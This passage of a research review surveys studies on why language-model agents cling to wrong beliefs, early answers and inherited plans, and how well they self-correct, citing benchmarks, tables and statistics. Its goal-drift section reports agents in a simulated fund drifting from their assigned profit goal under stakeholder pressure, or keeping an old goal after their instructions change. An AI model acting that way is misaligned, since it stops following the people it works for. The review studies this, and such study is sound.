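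A model's belief here means the answer it is inclined to give. The researchers stopped a run, added a yes-or-no question such as whether the key was in the box, and compared the model's logits for "yes" and "no". Logits are the scores from which a model computes the probability of each next token. Some questions invite a "yes" whatever the facts, so the researchers also asked each one without any history and subtracted the result:

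belief value = y × [(yes − no, with the history) − (yes − no, without it)].

Here y is +1 if the correct answer is yes and −1 if it is no, so a positive value means the model leans towards the truth. Suppose the knife is on the countertop and the correct answer is yes. If the logit for "yes" is 1.5 below the logit for "no" with the history, and 0.5 above it without the history, the belief value is −2.

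They applied this to 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning had ignored a new observation. Before the previous action, the belief value was close to zero. After the agent acted, but before it saw the result, the value was strongly negative, meaning the agent now expected something false. The observation then moved the value slightly towards the truth, but it stayed negative.

So the observation had some effect, and most of the failure was in revising the belief. The shift was also small by the Bayesian standard. The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the odds of one against the other. In the example with two failures, each failure should change the log-odds by ln 8, or about 2.1. A knife in plain view is much stronger evidence than an error message, so it should change them by more.

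To test whether the wrong belief caused the wrong action, Wang, Leong and colleagues added a description of the environment's true state to the history. The belief value became positive and the agents completed markedly more of the tasks, which suggests that they could act well once their belief was right. But the description may also have contained facts missing from the original observation, and those could have helped on their own.

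The length of the history was not the main cause. When the researchers cut it to the last two turns, the agent still ignored the observation in 95% of the cases. The cut also removed any early plan the agent had not restated. Belief inertia can therefore begin with an expectation only one action old, without attachment to an early plan.

The researchers chose the 100 cases because the agent had ignored something, so the cases are little evidence of how commonly wrong beliefs persist. The models they trained were also small, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, and some of the neglect may be due to poor reading ability.

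The remedy makes the agent write down what it expected from its last action, compare this with what it saw, and restate the situation. With DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model, the success rate in unfamiliar ALFWorld homes rose from 47.6% to 49.8%. Telling the model to reflect several times used more reasoning tokens but gave 46.3%, so extra thinking alone does not explain the gain. The small trained models gained more. One with 3 billion parameters, trained to imitate expert runs, rose from 19.9% to 49.0% on simulated science experiments. The remedy also replaces much of the history with a short description of the situation, so the shorter input may account for part of the improvement.

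*Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes *BeliefWeaver*, a system that uses a program instead of the model to calculate beliefs. The program stores a probability for each possible repair and lowers it when attempts fail or a test contradicts the idea behind the repair. These probabilities are kept when the agent undoes its work and returns to an earlier state. The program also runs a quick diagnostic test before it lets the agent pursue a repair, much like the "check first" column above. Across 113 terminal tasks, the average score was 5.1 percentage points higher than when the same agent just continued. The comparison agent had no saved states to return to, so the gain reflects the whole system, and the belief updates may have contributed little.

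### When a tool stops working

In the household cases, the agent had to draw a conclusion from what it saw. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent explicit evidence instead. The benchmark has 830 questions about databases and 4,450 functions that an agent can find through a search tool. Every question has at least two solutions that share no functions, often one direct function and a chain of smaller ones. When the agent calls its first function towards a solution, the environment can disable that function and return a message that it is unavailable and that the agent should try a different one.

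All five models did much worse when this happened. The last column of the table is a rough prediction, explained below.

| Model | All functions working | First choice disabled | First column squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% | 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% | 41.1% |

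Wang, Hager and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to form and carry out backup plans. But an agent whose first choice stops working has to find two solutions instead of one, which is harder even if it has no attachment to its first plan. If the second solution were as hard to find as the first, and the two searches were independent, accuracy would be the square of normal accuracy. The results are close to that on average. In practice, some questions are easy to solve both ways, so an unattached agent should do better than the square. Plan anchoring could explain this shortfall, which is much smaller than the full drop in accuracy.

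The failed runs suggest the same thing. In 53% to 66% of them, depending on the model, the right function never appeared in the search results. In another 12% to 26%, it appeared but the agent never used it. An agent that keeps wording its searches around the old plan would miss the right function, but so would one that is bad at searching, and these counts can't distinguish between the two.

A second set-up removed the search tool and listed the functions in the prompt. When the list held only the three functions needed for the two solutions, Qwen2.5 lost little accuracy if one of them failed. When it held 81, accuracy after a failure was below 40%. The model could evidently read the message and change course when the alternative was easy to find. It usually failed at finding another plan, a step that comes after giving up the old one.

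Misplaced persistence showed more clearly when the researchers removed every function that could solve the question. Llama 3.3 often gave up before it ran out of turns, but Qwen2.5 generally kept trying until the end, although by then it had plenty of evidence that nothing would work.

### Answering before the request is complete

In a conversation, the evidence against an early answer often comes from the user. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems, and split each into pieces. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

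In one of the problems, a boy named Jay is making snowballs. The user first asks how long he will take to be ready, then adds that he makes 20 an hour and wants 60. At this point, three hours is a sensible answer. In the last message, the user adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, which leaves a net gain of 12 an hour, so the correct answer is five hours. A model that still answers "three hours" has kept its earlier conclusion after new information made it wrong.

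Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, models that received an instruction in pieces over multiple turns scored on average 39% lower, in relative terms, than when they received it all at once. Models that received all the pieces as a single list did 95.1% as well as with the original instruction, so splitting it had not removed anything important. The models mostly became less reliable, with a gap of about 50 points between the best and worst conversations for the same instruction. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even when the instruction came in only two pieces.

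Laban and colleagues give several reasons. Models offer full answers too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on those answers when new information arrives. They also write long replies that add more assumptions, and they neglect the middle of the conversation. Only the reliance on earlier answers is plan anchoring, since a model that overlooks a message from the middle, for example, has failed to notice the evidence.

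One of their tests helps to separate these. At the end of the conversation, the simulated user repeated every piece in a single message, and the model got one more try. The figures below cover four of the six tasks.

| Model | All pieces in one message | Piece by piece | Piece by piece, then all repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4% | 50.4% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 59.1% | 76.6% |

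The repeated message put the full request at the end of both models' input, where they were least likely to overlook it. They still did much worse than models that received the same list with nothing before it. GPT-4o failed in 40.9% of the piece-by-piece conversations, and repeating the request corrected about 43% of those failures. Its results with the single list imply that it would have solved at least 78% of those failed problems if it had started afresh.

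This comes close to the test for plan anchoring, because the model receives the same information with and without its earlier attempts. The comparison is imperfect, since the history also contains the user's scattered messages. Şenol's experiment with split arithmetic problems partly addresses this by removing only the model's own replies from its input, and GPT-4o-mini then did much better.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) instead attributes the failures to models misreading what the user wants from an incomplete message. Its proposed remedy, a second model that turns the user's ambiguous messages into explicit instructions, recovered much of the lost performance. Models may well answer too soon because they misjudge whether the user has finished. The explanation is less convincing for failures that occur after the user has repeated the entire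 request, because by then the message is as explicit as the single list.

### Settling early is not the same as refusing to change

In Laban and colleagues' conversations, the later messages always made the early answer incomplete. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, asked whether early commitment can be detected without knowing which answer is right. They ran Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required it to search for evidence, and recorded its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The more similar these were across a question's ten runs by the fourth step, the less the runs tended to vary in length (a correlation of −0.35).

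Much of this correlation arises because runs that retrieve the same documents have similar inputs, which lead to similar hidden states and similar behavior. The correlation almost disappeared when Mehta and Datta controlled for overlap in the retrieved text. The measure also couldn't distinguish sound commitment from harmful commitment, because hidden states were about as similar for questions the model consistently answered wrongly as for those it answered correctly.

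The researchers then tried to induce commitment. After the third step, one group of runs received an instruction to commit to a reasoning strategy, another received neutral text of the same length, and a third continued as normal.

| Condition | Variation in run length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No added text | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral text | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.095 | 90.8% |

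Variation here is the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by the average number. The instruction reduced variation by 28% compared with the neutral text and by 15% compared with no added text, though the 15% reduction could have been due to chance. Accuracy did not detectably change.

The absence of harm is only weak reassurance. Without the instruction, the model was already consistently right on 89 of the 100 questions, so there were few cases in which committing to a wrong idea could have led to worse answers. The study also measured how similar repeated runs were, and it never observed an agent rejecting contrary evidence. It does not establish that such a failure occurred, so it cannot show whether the problem lies in noticing the evidence, revising or acting.

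### Taking over another agent's course

An agent can also keep to a course it did not choose. The experiments on this use a trading simulation introduced in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025). A model manages a fund's investments, one quarter per step, and its standing instructions set its goal as either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it owns. News stories and stakeholder emails push it towards the other goal. In some runs, the instructions first assign a temporary goal, and the agent must recognise when that phase is over and switch goals.

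Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal. Arike and colleagues measured it by what agents bought and what they failed to sell. After the goal changed, failing to sell was the more common error. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost nothing unsuitable, but it kept more of its old holdings the longer the temporary phase had lasted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best and never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs.

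To test whether input length caused the drift, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with a message of equal length that repeated one token. Most models then drifted much less. In another test, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with random strings. Drift rose with the number of random replies, as it would if models continued whatever pattern they found in the history. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive. Most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant, and an agent that imitates random strings cannot trade, which automatically gives it a high drift score.

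*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiments with newer models. The models were told to maximise profits and were pressed for 30 quarters to care about emissions. The newer models showed practically no drift, while the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. The researchers then gave each newer model the full history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let it manage the fund for ten more quarters under the original instructions.

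Many of the models that had resisted the pressure when they faced it themselves now continued the drift. In a harder version, GPT-4o-mini pursued low emissions for 32 quarters as a temporary goal, then ran the fund for ten quarters when it should have been maximising profits, before handing over. The last column below comes from a third test, with no other model involved. Each model spent 15 quarters maximising profits, then the researchers rewrote its standing instructions to call for low emissions. "Thinking" marks the variants that wrote out their reasoning first.

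| Model | After 30 quarters of drift under pressure | After a missed change of goal | When its own instructions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned to the goal | Returned to the goal | Switched |
| GPT-5-mini | Returned to the goal | Did not return consistently | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | Usually knew the goal, some drift | Did not return consistently | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Continued the drift | Did not return consistently | Switched |
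| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | Usually knew the goal, some drift | Did not return consistently | Mostly switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Some drift | Did not return consistently | Kept the old goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Continued the drift | Did not return consistently | Kept the old goal |

The failures in these columns were of different kinds. When the standing instructions changed, nothing in the later text announced the change, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept ranking stocks by growth, apparently because it had not noticed the new goal. With thinking switched on, the same model recognised that its portfolio was the opposite of what its instructions required and decided to sell.

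Most models noticed the missed change of goal and correctly named profit as the new goal, but they only partly acted on it. They put each new quarter's money into profitable stocks but did not sell the low-emission stocks that GPT-4o-mini had left them.

Qwen3-235B did the same in a run it had managed from the start. It wrote that its mandate was to use all the fund's capital to maximise returns, and it described two holdings as severe underperformers and prime candidates for sale. It then kept both, citing the lack of an explicit order to sell.

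Keeping old stocks can greatly raise the drift score. When all the money is invested, the score is the share held in stocks that serve the wrong goal. Suppose GPT-4o-mini spent 42 equal quarterly budgets on low-emission stocks, and its successor spent the next ten on profitable ones without selling anything. Ignoring price changes, the final score would be 0.81, even though every purchase by the new model was correct. A high score after a takeover can therefore mean either that the new model adopted the wrong goal or only that it did not sell the stocks it inherited.

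Unclear instructions explain some of this. Menon and colleagues compared two versions of the standing instructions, one of which stated that the budget included earlier investments that the agent could sell. GPT-5-mini returned fully to the profit goal only with that version. Most other models improved slightly or not at all, so this ambiguity was at most a small part of their problem.

The history also gave the new model some grounds for continuing. In the simulation, an agent that drifts receives messages praising its change of direction, so the new model read a record in which the fund's stakeholders seemed pleased. A person taking over the job might wonder whether the policy had changed without an announcement, but the instructions told the agent to ignore emissions completely, and by the standard set out earlier, approving emails should not outweigh an explicit order. The results may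 also depend on the particular history, because every takeover in the 30-quarter test continued the same GPT-4o-mini run.

A general habit of ranking user messages above standing instructions does not explain the pattern. When a user message openly contradicted the assigned goal, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the goal in every run. Qwen3-235B kept to it the next most often, yet it was among the worst models after a takeover. The Gemini models usually followed the user but switched reliably when their standing instructions changed.

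Menon and colleagues also tested takeovers in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged it to go by medical need. Most models recovered. Only Qwen3-235B drifted notably after taking over from a run under pressure, and only Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully after a change of goal. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. How long mistakes last may matter as much. Up to four patients leave the queue at every step, so an inherited mistake soon disappears even if the agent does nothing, whereas an unwanted stock stays in the portfolio until the agent sells it.

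## What models can and cannot correct unaided

Some of the models that took over the trading fund recognised that they held the wrong stocks but still didn't sell them. Noticing an error is only part of correcting it. Tests, tools and people can help an agent with the rest. Without that help, the agent depends on unaided self-correction, which means finding and fixing its own error with no new information.

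Suppose a model writes 5 × 16 = 96 partway through a longer calculation. To correct this, it has to detect that there is an error, find the faulty line, work out the right value (80), and use 80 from then on. A failure at any of these four steps can lead to the same wrong answer. To tell these failures apart, researchers do some of the steps for the model and test whether it can do the rest.

Too much suspicion is also harmful, because a model may "correct" answers that were right. Suppose a model answers a share a of questions correctly. On review, it changes a share h of its right answers to wrong ones and a share f of its wrong answers to right ones. Its new accuracy is

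a(1 − h) + (1 − a)f,

which is an improvement only if f/h is greater than a/(1 − a). A model that is right half the time gains from a review if f is larger than h. A model that is right 95.5% of the time gains only if f is more than 21 times as large as h.

### Suspecting an error

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether review helps when nobody tells the model if its answer is right. Each model answered a question, then reviewed its answer and answered again, up to twice.

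| Model | Questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | School mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | School mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | School mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

GPT-4 had little room to improve in mathematics because it initially solved 191 of 200 problems. Getting ten right answers wrong on review would have outweighed correcting all nine errors. GPT-3.5 had much more room to improve on the common-sense questions, but its accuracy halved. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant to the question, and that asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards another option.

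The size of the loss depended on the model and on the wording of the request. With the mildest of three wordings, GPT-4-Turbo's final score on each test was half a percentage point below its first, a difference of one question in 200. Llama 2 lost more than 20 percentage points after two reviews with every wording. Neither model improved with any of the wordings. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

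Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction, but Huang and colleagues found that the models had received hidden help. In some experiments, a program compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the review as soon as the answer was right. The model therefore could not change a right answer to a wrong one, and every further request implied that its last answer was wrong. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Each question has five options, so guessing at random among the untried ones would have raised accuracy to 87.9% after two more attempts.

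In a writing task, the gain came from the review request, which explained the task more fully than the original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put a fuller explanation in the original prompt, first answers scored 81.8%, and a review lowered this to 75.1%. Other gains came from giving the model more attempts. Copies of a model that debated mathematics problems scored 83.0% using nine responses per problem, but a majority vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%. Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the wider literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) and set out the conditions under which self-correction succeeds.

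### Errors that a model misses only in its own text

Since 2023, developers have trained many models to reason, and these models check their work as they write it. Researchers have also designed experiments to test whether a model that misses an error is unable to catch it or just doesn't check for it.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In the simplest case, the question is what 1 + 1 equals, and the error is "The answer is 3." When this sentence was in the user's message, the model objected and gave the right answer. When it was in the model's own reply, the model ended its turn without correcting the error.

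The table gives average accuracy for 14 open-weight models without reasoning training. For the last column, Tsui added "Wait" after the error and let the model continue.

| Type of question | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

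Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

Claude Sonnet 4 solved 97.4% of the school problems when the error was in the user's message but only 65.5% when the error was in the model's own reply, a relative drop, or "blind spot", of 33%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% for the 14 models over all three sets, and adding "Wait" reduced that average by 89.3%.

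The word "Wait" contains no information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to correct most of these errors but lacked something to start a check. Tsui attributes this to training text. In several widely used collections of example answers, the typical answer contained no words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning-trained models, the typical answer contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

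Tsui also calculated, for two small models, the average difference between a model's hidden states when an error was in its own reply and when the same error was in the user's message. Subtracting a multiple of this difference while Llama-3.1-8B processed an error in its own reply raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%. It reached 65.2% when the errors were in the user's message. Adding "Wait" barely changed the hidden states in this direction, so it seems to work in a different way.

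The comparison changes the error's position as well as its apparent source. An error in the user's message comes before a new reply, whereas one in the model's reply comes partway through its turn. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effects of source and position. On the trivial questions, the model could also reasonably stop after the planted sentence, which was already a complete answer. That can't be the main explanation for the blind spot, though, because the blind spot was larger in school mathematics, where the errors were in multi-step solutions.

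Every item in the benchmark also contained an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer, which was the main danger in the 2023 experiments.

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They let a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had another model alter a detail, such as a decimal point or an arithmetic operation, and let the first model continue as if the altered text were its own, without asking it to check anything. In one problem, a worker's overtime rate was 1.2 times normal pay, but the altered text used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B continued with the wrong rate, then noted that the problem gave 1.2 and redid the calculation.

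The table shows how many school mathematics problems the models solved. In the last column, the altered beginning came from a different model.

| Model | No alteration | Own beginning altered | Another model's beginning altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
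| QwQ 32B (reasoning-trained) | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning-trained) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

Silver and colleagues take this as evidence that models correct themselves more often than the literature suggests, even without reasoning training. Their results are broadly consistent with Tsui's. On Tsui's school problems, Qwen 2.5 72B recovered from an error in its own reply 58.0% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 27.5% of the time, so in both experiments large ordinary models corrected themselves in roughly a quarter to three-fifths of cases. Silver and colleagues compare this rate with the poor results of earlier research, while Tsui compares it with how often the same models correct errors in somebody else's text.

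QwQ's results suggest that whether a model checks its reasoning can depend on the style of the preceding text. QwQ recovered from two-thirds of the alterations to its own text but only a quarter of those to another model's. Silver and colleagues found that it often didn't begin its usual self-questioning when the preceding text was in an unfamiliar style. DeepSeek-R1 did not have this problem.

### Locating the error

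Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested finding mistakes separately from fixing them. The models they tested generally struggled to find mistakes in reasoning, even in clear-cut cases. When the researchers gave a model the location of the mistake and had it continue from there, its performance improved on all five reasoning tasks. They concluded that finding mistakes was the bottleneck. But giving the location also tells the model that a mistake exists, so the model did not have to suspect one on its own.

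*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models had trouble identifying where a student's solution went wrong, even when they were also given the correct solution.

Agent runs are harder to check than mathematics, because a step can be reasonable without advancing the task. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 runs by five models on tasks such as web research and customer service. Human experts labelled each of the 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or wrong, and 20 models then tried to do the same from the recorded text.

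| Model acting as judge | Steps labelled correctly | Runs with the first error identified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B (2507), with reasoning | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 57.1% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.3% | 37.5% |

Even the best judge failed to identify the first error in about a third of runs, although it labelled more than four-fifths of individual steps correctly. Fan and colleagues suggest that the consequences of an early mistake are easier to recognise than the mistake itself. Their labelling rule contributes to the difference, because it also marks later steps as wrong if they depend on an earlier error. A judge can therefore label most of the steps that follow from a mistake correctly without identifying the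 mistake itself.

The scores for first errors may overstate models' ability, especially that of weak models. Fan and colleagues counted it as a success when a run contained no error and the judge reported none, so a judge that never reported an error would get credit for every flawless run. The strongest closed and open models both tended to label too many steps as helpful.

The judges also had advantages that an agent in the middle of a run lacks. They could read the whole run, including what happened after the error, and they were asked to look for wrong steps. The runs were short, averaging between 3 and 16 steps depending on the kind of task and whether the agent succeeded. An agent reviewing hundreds of its own actions would probably find it harder to locate an error. But a test result that conflicts with a step may give an agent more reason to examine that step closely, and the benchmark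 doesn't measure how well agents find errors with that kind of help.

### Producing something better

Finding an error is of little use if the model can't produce a better answer. On Tsui's school problems, the models usually could, giving the right answer 88.1% of the time when the error was in the user's message. But another model had planted these errors in solutions to fairly easy problems. A model's own mistakes are more likely to occur where it lacks the necessary knowledge or skill.

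Tsui tested this with real mistakes that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected. When the same mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models corrected 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the source of the questions. The models were therefore able to correct at least that share. They may have been unable to correct the rest, or they may have failed to notice the errors even in somebody else's text.

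The 64.5% blind spot shows that a model can fail to use an ability it has. But it can explain only so much, because most of the real mistakes in this test remained even when they were attributed to another speaker. Larger models might have corrected more of them, so the result may not apply there. Tyen and colleagues' results are more encouraging, because they used mistakes that language models had made and found that giving models the location helped. Together, the two studies suggest that a model needs to be given the location of its real mistakes, and that presenting them as somebody else's work is usually not enough.

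Producing a better answer can also take much more text. Sinha and colleagues tried a self-checking prompt in the running-sum task. At every turn, the model had to check its previous total and, if necessary, recalculate the whole sum before adding the new number. Gemma 3 models that reasoned in writing became more accurate in the early turns. But the checks made each reply much longer, so the models filled the context window sooner and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply.

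Each check takes more work as the run gets longer. Recalculating the total at turn 100 takes 100 additions. Recalculating it at every turn takes 5,050 additions over the whole run, compared with 100 for updating the previous total each turn. The extra additions also make errors more likely. If a model got one addition in 1,000 wrong, a full recalculation at turn 100 would contain a mistake 9.5% of the time, while an update from a correct total would be wrong 0.1% of the time.

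The reasoning-trained Qwen3 models, which had little self-conditioning to correct, hardly benefited from the prompt. Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning and found that the models overthought the task and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

### Acting on the correction

A model may work out the right value without ever rejecting the wrong one. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *The Self-Correction Illusion* by planting a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in an agent's own reasoning. They kept only tasks in which the agent carried on for two turns without correcting the claim. They then told the agent to audit its reasoning and identify any wrong intermediate result.

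In some conditions, they left the false claim in the agent's reasoning and also repeated it word for word elsewhere. The copy appeared as a user message, a tool output or a note marked "memory" in a system message, which normally carries standing instructions. A language model then judged whether the agent had explicitly said the claim was wrong.

| Model and task | Audit instruction only | Claim repeated in the most effective message | Message type |
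|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 16.7% | 70.0% | Memory |
| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 0% | 86.7% | Memory |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ordering puzzles | 0% | 93.3% | User |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40.0% | 90.0% | User |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, arithmetic | 66.7% | 90.0% | Memory |
| GPT-OSS-20B, arithmetic | 76.7% | 93.3% | User or memory |

Chen, Su and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and task. In ten of them, at least one type of message produced a statistically significant increase in explicit correction, of between 23 and 93 percentage points. Nine of the ten remained significant after the researchers adjusted for multiple comparisons.

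Each combination had only 30 tasks, so the 23-point gain for Gemini amounts to seven tasks. The larger gains are too big to be due to chance, but their exact size is uncertain. The researchers also selected tasks in which the agent had already missed the error, so the percentages don't measure how often agents overlook errors in ordinary use.

Repeating a claim draws the agent's attention to the location of its error, but this explains only a small part of the increase in identified errors. Chen, Su and colleagues tested this by repeating the claim inside the agent's own reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B then identified the error 23.3% of the time, compared with 70.0% with the memory note.

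Qwen2.5-72B seems to have responded mainly to the description of the claim as something stored or looked up, and less to the formal role of the message. A system message with the tag "retrieved" raised the model's rate to 63.3%, while one with a meaningless tag instead of "memory" raised it to only 30.0%. Putting the claim in plain brackets raised it to 33.3%.

These percentages measure how often agents named the error, but agents often reached the right answer without naming it. With only the audit instruction, Qwen2.5-72B explicitly rejected the false claim in 16.7% of tasks but gave the right final answer in 76.7%. Llama 3.3 70B never explicitly rejected it but was right in 70.0% of tasks. Repeating the claim in another message did not significantly change final accuracy. Llama made explicit corrections most often with the memory note, but its final accuracy was also lowest with the note,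 at 56.7%, although that drop could be due to chance.

Silent correction is enough for a single question, but it may be a problem for an agent, because the false claim stays in the history uncontradicted and a later turn may rely on it. In another test by Chen, Su and colleagues, with a different prompt and problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved before, a false claim in the model's own reasoning ended up in its final answer about 83% of the time. When the same claim came from the user, a tool or a memory note, it did so at most 3.3% of the time. But telling the model to treat the memory as true and not verify it raised the rate for memory notes to 70%.

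Explicitly rejecting an error does not guarantee a good next step. Cheng and colleagues found that a model can judge a draft to be wrong and still stay close to the draft's approach. In the agent runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, noticing the first mistake made little difference to whether the agent succeeded.

### Which step is weakest

When an error is simple, the hardest step for large models without reasoning training is suspecting that it exists. They can correct most planted errors in school mathematics, but often don't start a check when the error is in their own text. A general instruction to be suspicious does not solve this well, because the model also has to recognise when its answer is right. Warning Qwen2.5-72B that its previous thoughts might contain errors reduced the share of errors it named from 16.7% to 3.3%.

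Smaller models often also struggle to produce a better answer. Llama-3.1-8B solved only 18.1% of Tsui's harder mathematics problems when the error was in the user's message, and adding "Wait" to its own reply gave almost the same result, 19.4%. Prompting it to check therefore brought it to the limit of its ability on these problems, which was low.

Strong reasoning-trained models usually suspect planted errors without help. DeepSeek-R1 recovered from most alterations to its reasoning and, in a small test by Chen, Su and colleagues, named the false claim in all 57 trials. Locating the error is probably their weakest step in agent work, because the best judges in AgentProcessBench often missed the first mistake, even in short runs. The evidence on correcting the error is too limited to rank that step with confidence, because naming an error and answering one question correctly are both easier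 than getting a long run back on course.

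## Do larger or reasoning-trained models resist

Larger models make fewer errors, but they may be just as sensitive as smaller ones to the errors in their history. Reasoning training seemed to remove that sensitivity in the running-sum experiment, but not in several other tasks.

### Larger models err less often but still react to errors

Sinha and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion. All but the smallest in each family got the first step right every time. The larger models went many more turns before their first mistake, and the benefit of size showed no sign of levelling off.

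Increasing model size also largely removed long-context degradation, at least up to 100 turns, but it did not remove self-conditioning. Even the models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, became less accurate as the induced error rate in that history rose.

A larger model can therefore do better on long tasks without being any less sensitive to errors. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each error adds two percentage points to a model's chance of making another. Over 100 steps, a model that starts with a 1% chance of error makes 3.1 errors on average, while one that starts at 0.1% makes only 0.3, even though each error raises both models' error rates by the same amount.

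One caption in the paper makes the stronger claim that self-conditioning increases with model size, but whether it does can depend on the measure. Suppose a history full of errors lowers a small model's accuracy from 60% to 40% and a large model's from 99% to 90%. The small model loses more percentage points, but its odds of an error rise 2.25-fold, compared with 11-fold for the large model. The safer conclusion is that size did not eliminate the effect.

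Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because a language model is trained to produce the most likely continuation of its input, and larger models do this better. This ability helps when the input contains good examples but hurts when it contains mistakes.

If this explanation is right, a model that sees a history in which every wrong total came from adding 10 too many should start adding 10 too many as well, and a larger model should do so more consistently. Nobody has yet tested this in the running sum. New errors that don't resemble the planted ones would be evidence against the explanation, as would a finding that larger models are less sensitive to errors than smaller ones that do equally well with a correct history. Gumaan's experiment with failed tool calls is already evidence against it, since copying became weaker with size in the SmolLM2 family, but the largest of those models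 had only 1.7 billion parameters.

On other tasks, larger models do not consistently resist wrong drafts better than smaller ones. Averaged over the eight tasks that Cheng and colleagues used, a wrong draft lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score by 32 percentage points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 17. Size made little difference in the other two families. The smaller and larger Qwen3 models lost 23 and 22 points, and the Nemotron models lost 17 and 19.

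*Pigeonholing* reports similarly mixed results for small models. After five earlier turns with the same wrong answer, 65% of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's mistakes repeated that answer, compared with 83% for the 7-billion version. In the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, the larger model repeated the wrong answer slightly less often. Being good at a question offered little protection, since a model's accuracy before seeing a wrong answer was only weakly correlated with its accuracy afterward.

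Increasing a model's size may improve its memory more than its resistance to errors. In Serval's ledger task, failures to recognise a repeated code became rarer as Qwen3's size increased from 8 to 14 to 32 billion parameters. But Serval planted the wrong counter value only in the 8-billion-parameter model, so it is unknown whether a larger one would have rejected it.

A model's general ability is also a poor predictor of how well it recovers. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found that the models that performed best with complete instructions did not necessarily lose the least performance when the instructions arrived in pieces. It traced part of the difference to the models' own earlier replies.

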